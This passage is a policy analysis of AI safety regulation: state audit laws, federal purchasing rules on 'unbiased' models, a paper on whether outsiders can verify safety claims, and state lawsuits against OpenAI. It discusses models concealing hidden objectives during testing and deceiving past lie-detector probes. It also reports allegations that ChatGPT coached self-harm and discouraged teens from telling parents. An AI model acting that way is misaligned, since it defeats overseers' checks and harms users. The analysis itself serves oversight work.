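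The penalties in both states are small for companies of this size. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and 0.01% for one with revenue of $10 billion.

### Illinois adds an auditor

New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement at first, but lawmakers removed it after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois then became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, in a law that its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The attorney general enforces the law, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists the penalties.

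From January 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that the company must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report. The firm describes the audits as examining models' risks and mitigations, but the law's text, as quoted by another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), requires an audit "of compliance" with the section on safety frameworks.

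On that narrower reading, the auditor mainly checks whether the company kept its promises. If a company's framework calls for a filter on weapons requests but sets no recall target, the company might pass the audit with a filter that misses half of those requests. It also chooses its own auditor, so it could still look for a lenient one.

### Federal purchasing rules on "unbiased" AI

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply the order.

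Every agency that invites bids for a language model must ask for the company's acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Companies often publish most of this anyway. System prompts and bias tests belong to an "enhanced" level that agencies may use if they think they need it. At that level, an agency can ask about:

- the system prompts, especially instructions for handling uncertain or disputed information
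- the types of output that filters block
- the results and methods of the company's own bias tests
- any prompts, filters or fine-tuning added by a reseller.

The memo's example of a bias test uses pairs of prompts on political topics, the method Anthropic published in November 2025. An agency could use the enhanced level to ask OpenAI how it ran its own political test, since the public has seen only ten of the questions. But the memo mentions results and methodology, not full prompt sets or code, so the agency might still be unable to rerun the test. Vought also tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

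The neutrality principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. This seems to give companies a reason to publish their prompts, since letting users read a slanted instruction might make it acceptable.

No independent party has to check what a company submits, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, criticises the memo for letting companies evaluate themselves. Agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend them, so Lawfare goes a little too far in saying that the memo gives those contracts a "free pass". If a company refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate its contract for default.

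Agencies have some freedom in how they apply the guidance. In May, the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turned it into mandatory purchasing rules for the whole department. The guidance memo does not bind national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### What 21 sets of rules assume that outsiders can check

A regulator who receives everything the law requires may still be unable to verify a company's claims. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examines this problem in 21 governance instruments, including laws, voluntary codes and companies' own safety frameworks.

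For each one, they estimated how much access an outsider would need to check the evidence it accepts. They used a five-step scale, adapted from Casper and colleagues: queries alone, documentation, grey-box access, white-box access and inspection by the state. They then compared these estimates with the best access that four independent evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025: the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI, which tests models' safeguards.

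An instrument was rated green if evaluators had enough access to check its claims, amber if special arrangements could provide the missing access, and red if checking required access that evaluators do not yet have on any scale. None of the 21 instruments was green for all its claims.

| Instrument | Evidence it accepts | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Behavioural tests and documentation | Amber |
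| California's SB 53 | Behavioural tests and documentation | Red |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Behavioural tests | Green for some claims, amber for others |

AI Verify did best because its claims are narrower. A company runs tests for properties such as bias and robustness and fills in a questionnaire, and someone else can repeat the tests. AI Verify was rated amber for claims about hidden objectives and deception, which the tests don't measure.

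Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can't establish that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing gives the same answers as a model without one. This argument is sound and doesn't depend on the ratings, which are much easier to dispute.

The researchers rate Article 55 amber and SB 53 red, although both accept the same kinds of evidence. They justify the red rating by arguing that tests and documents can't rule out hidden objectives, but this is equally true under Article 55. By their own formula, both might even be green, since Apollo Research already received documents as well as access for testing. A diagram in the paper also places SB 53 higher on the scale than the table does. The researchers seem to have rated SB 53 by the evidence they think its claims need rather than the evidence it accepts.

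**SB 53 may not require companies to prove that certain dangers are absent.** The law requires them to assess catastrophic risks and summarise the results, and it never mentions hidden objectives. The researchers infer that a meaningful summary would need such proof, but they acknowledge that lawmakers may have chosen to regulate companies' procedures because nobody can provide it.

The paper checks only four of its 21 ratings against the original legal texts. SB 53 is one of the four, yet the paper wrongly states that it has no civil penalties. The other 17 ratings rest on secondary sources and official summaries, so they deserve less confidence.

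The researchers tested whether their conclusion would hold under different ratings. They changed five disputed amber ratings to green for claims that behavioural tests can measure, and still found gaps. But they kept their assumption that such tests can't verify the absence of hidden objectives, which guaranteed they would find gaps. They also left the red ratings unchanged, and counted four of them although their table has three.

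Some ratings may also be out of date. METR now has employee-like access at Anthropic, and the Commission can request access to models under the AI Act. The researchers' measure covers routine voluntary access up to 2025, so it includes neither.

Under one proposal, laws would distinguish between claims that behavioural tests can support and claims that need evidence from inside the model. In a trial, evaluators would examine this internal evidence in a secure enclave. One requirement would be a probe of the model's internal activity with an AUROC of at least 0.95. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie, which suggests that a model could meet this standard on known forms of deception and still deceive people in a new way. The proposal also requires two other kinds of internal evidence, partly to avoid relying on any single method.

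### Lawsuits over safety claims

States can also act after a product has allegedly caused harm. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that the company broke consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

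Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that it encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general accused OpenAI of claiming ChatGPT was safe while it did such things. Florida had sued in June, and there are dozens of private suits.

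These are allegations, not findings by a court. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It added that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT.

Consumer protection suits can address many harms that SB 53 leaves out, because a company can be sued for misleading claims about teenagers' safety even when no catastrophe is involved. These suits can also cost companies far more than the penalties in the new AI laws. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over social media addiction among teenagers and resolved claims by nearly every state. It also promised stronger protections for children.

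A lawsuit can uncover evidence that a company would not publish voluntarily. Through a process called discovery, each side in an American civil case can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can order a company to comply.

Suppose a state's case includes a conversation in which ChatGPT encouraged a teenager to stop eating. The state's lawyers could request the system prompt in use that day, the filters' scores for each message and the thresholds that applied. With these records, an expert might be able to tell whether a filter missed the conversation or the system let it continue after a filter flagged it. Outsiders can't work this out from the filters and policies OpenAI has published.

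The lawyers could also request unpublished test results and staff messages about loosening a filter or delaying a launch. These can reveal what a company knew when it made a safety claim. Usage data could show how widely use varies around OpenAI's 15-minute average. If 1% of teenagers spent five hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent 12 minutes, the average would still be just under 15 minutes.

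The public might not see much of this evidence. Judges often let companies keep trade secrets confidential during a case, and a settlement can end the case before lawyers present the documents in open court. Discovery also can't produce test results that don't exist, so a company that never tested how often its filters miss conversations about eating disorders has no error rate to hand over, although its staff might have to explain under oath why they didn't test.

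Specific claims also carry more legal risk than vague ones. A state could use a company's own records to test its claim that a filter catches 95% of harmful messages, while a company can defend "we take safety seriously" by pointing to almost any effort.
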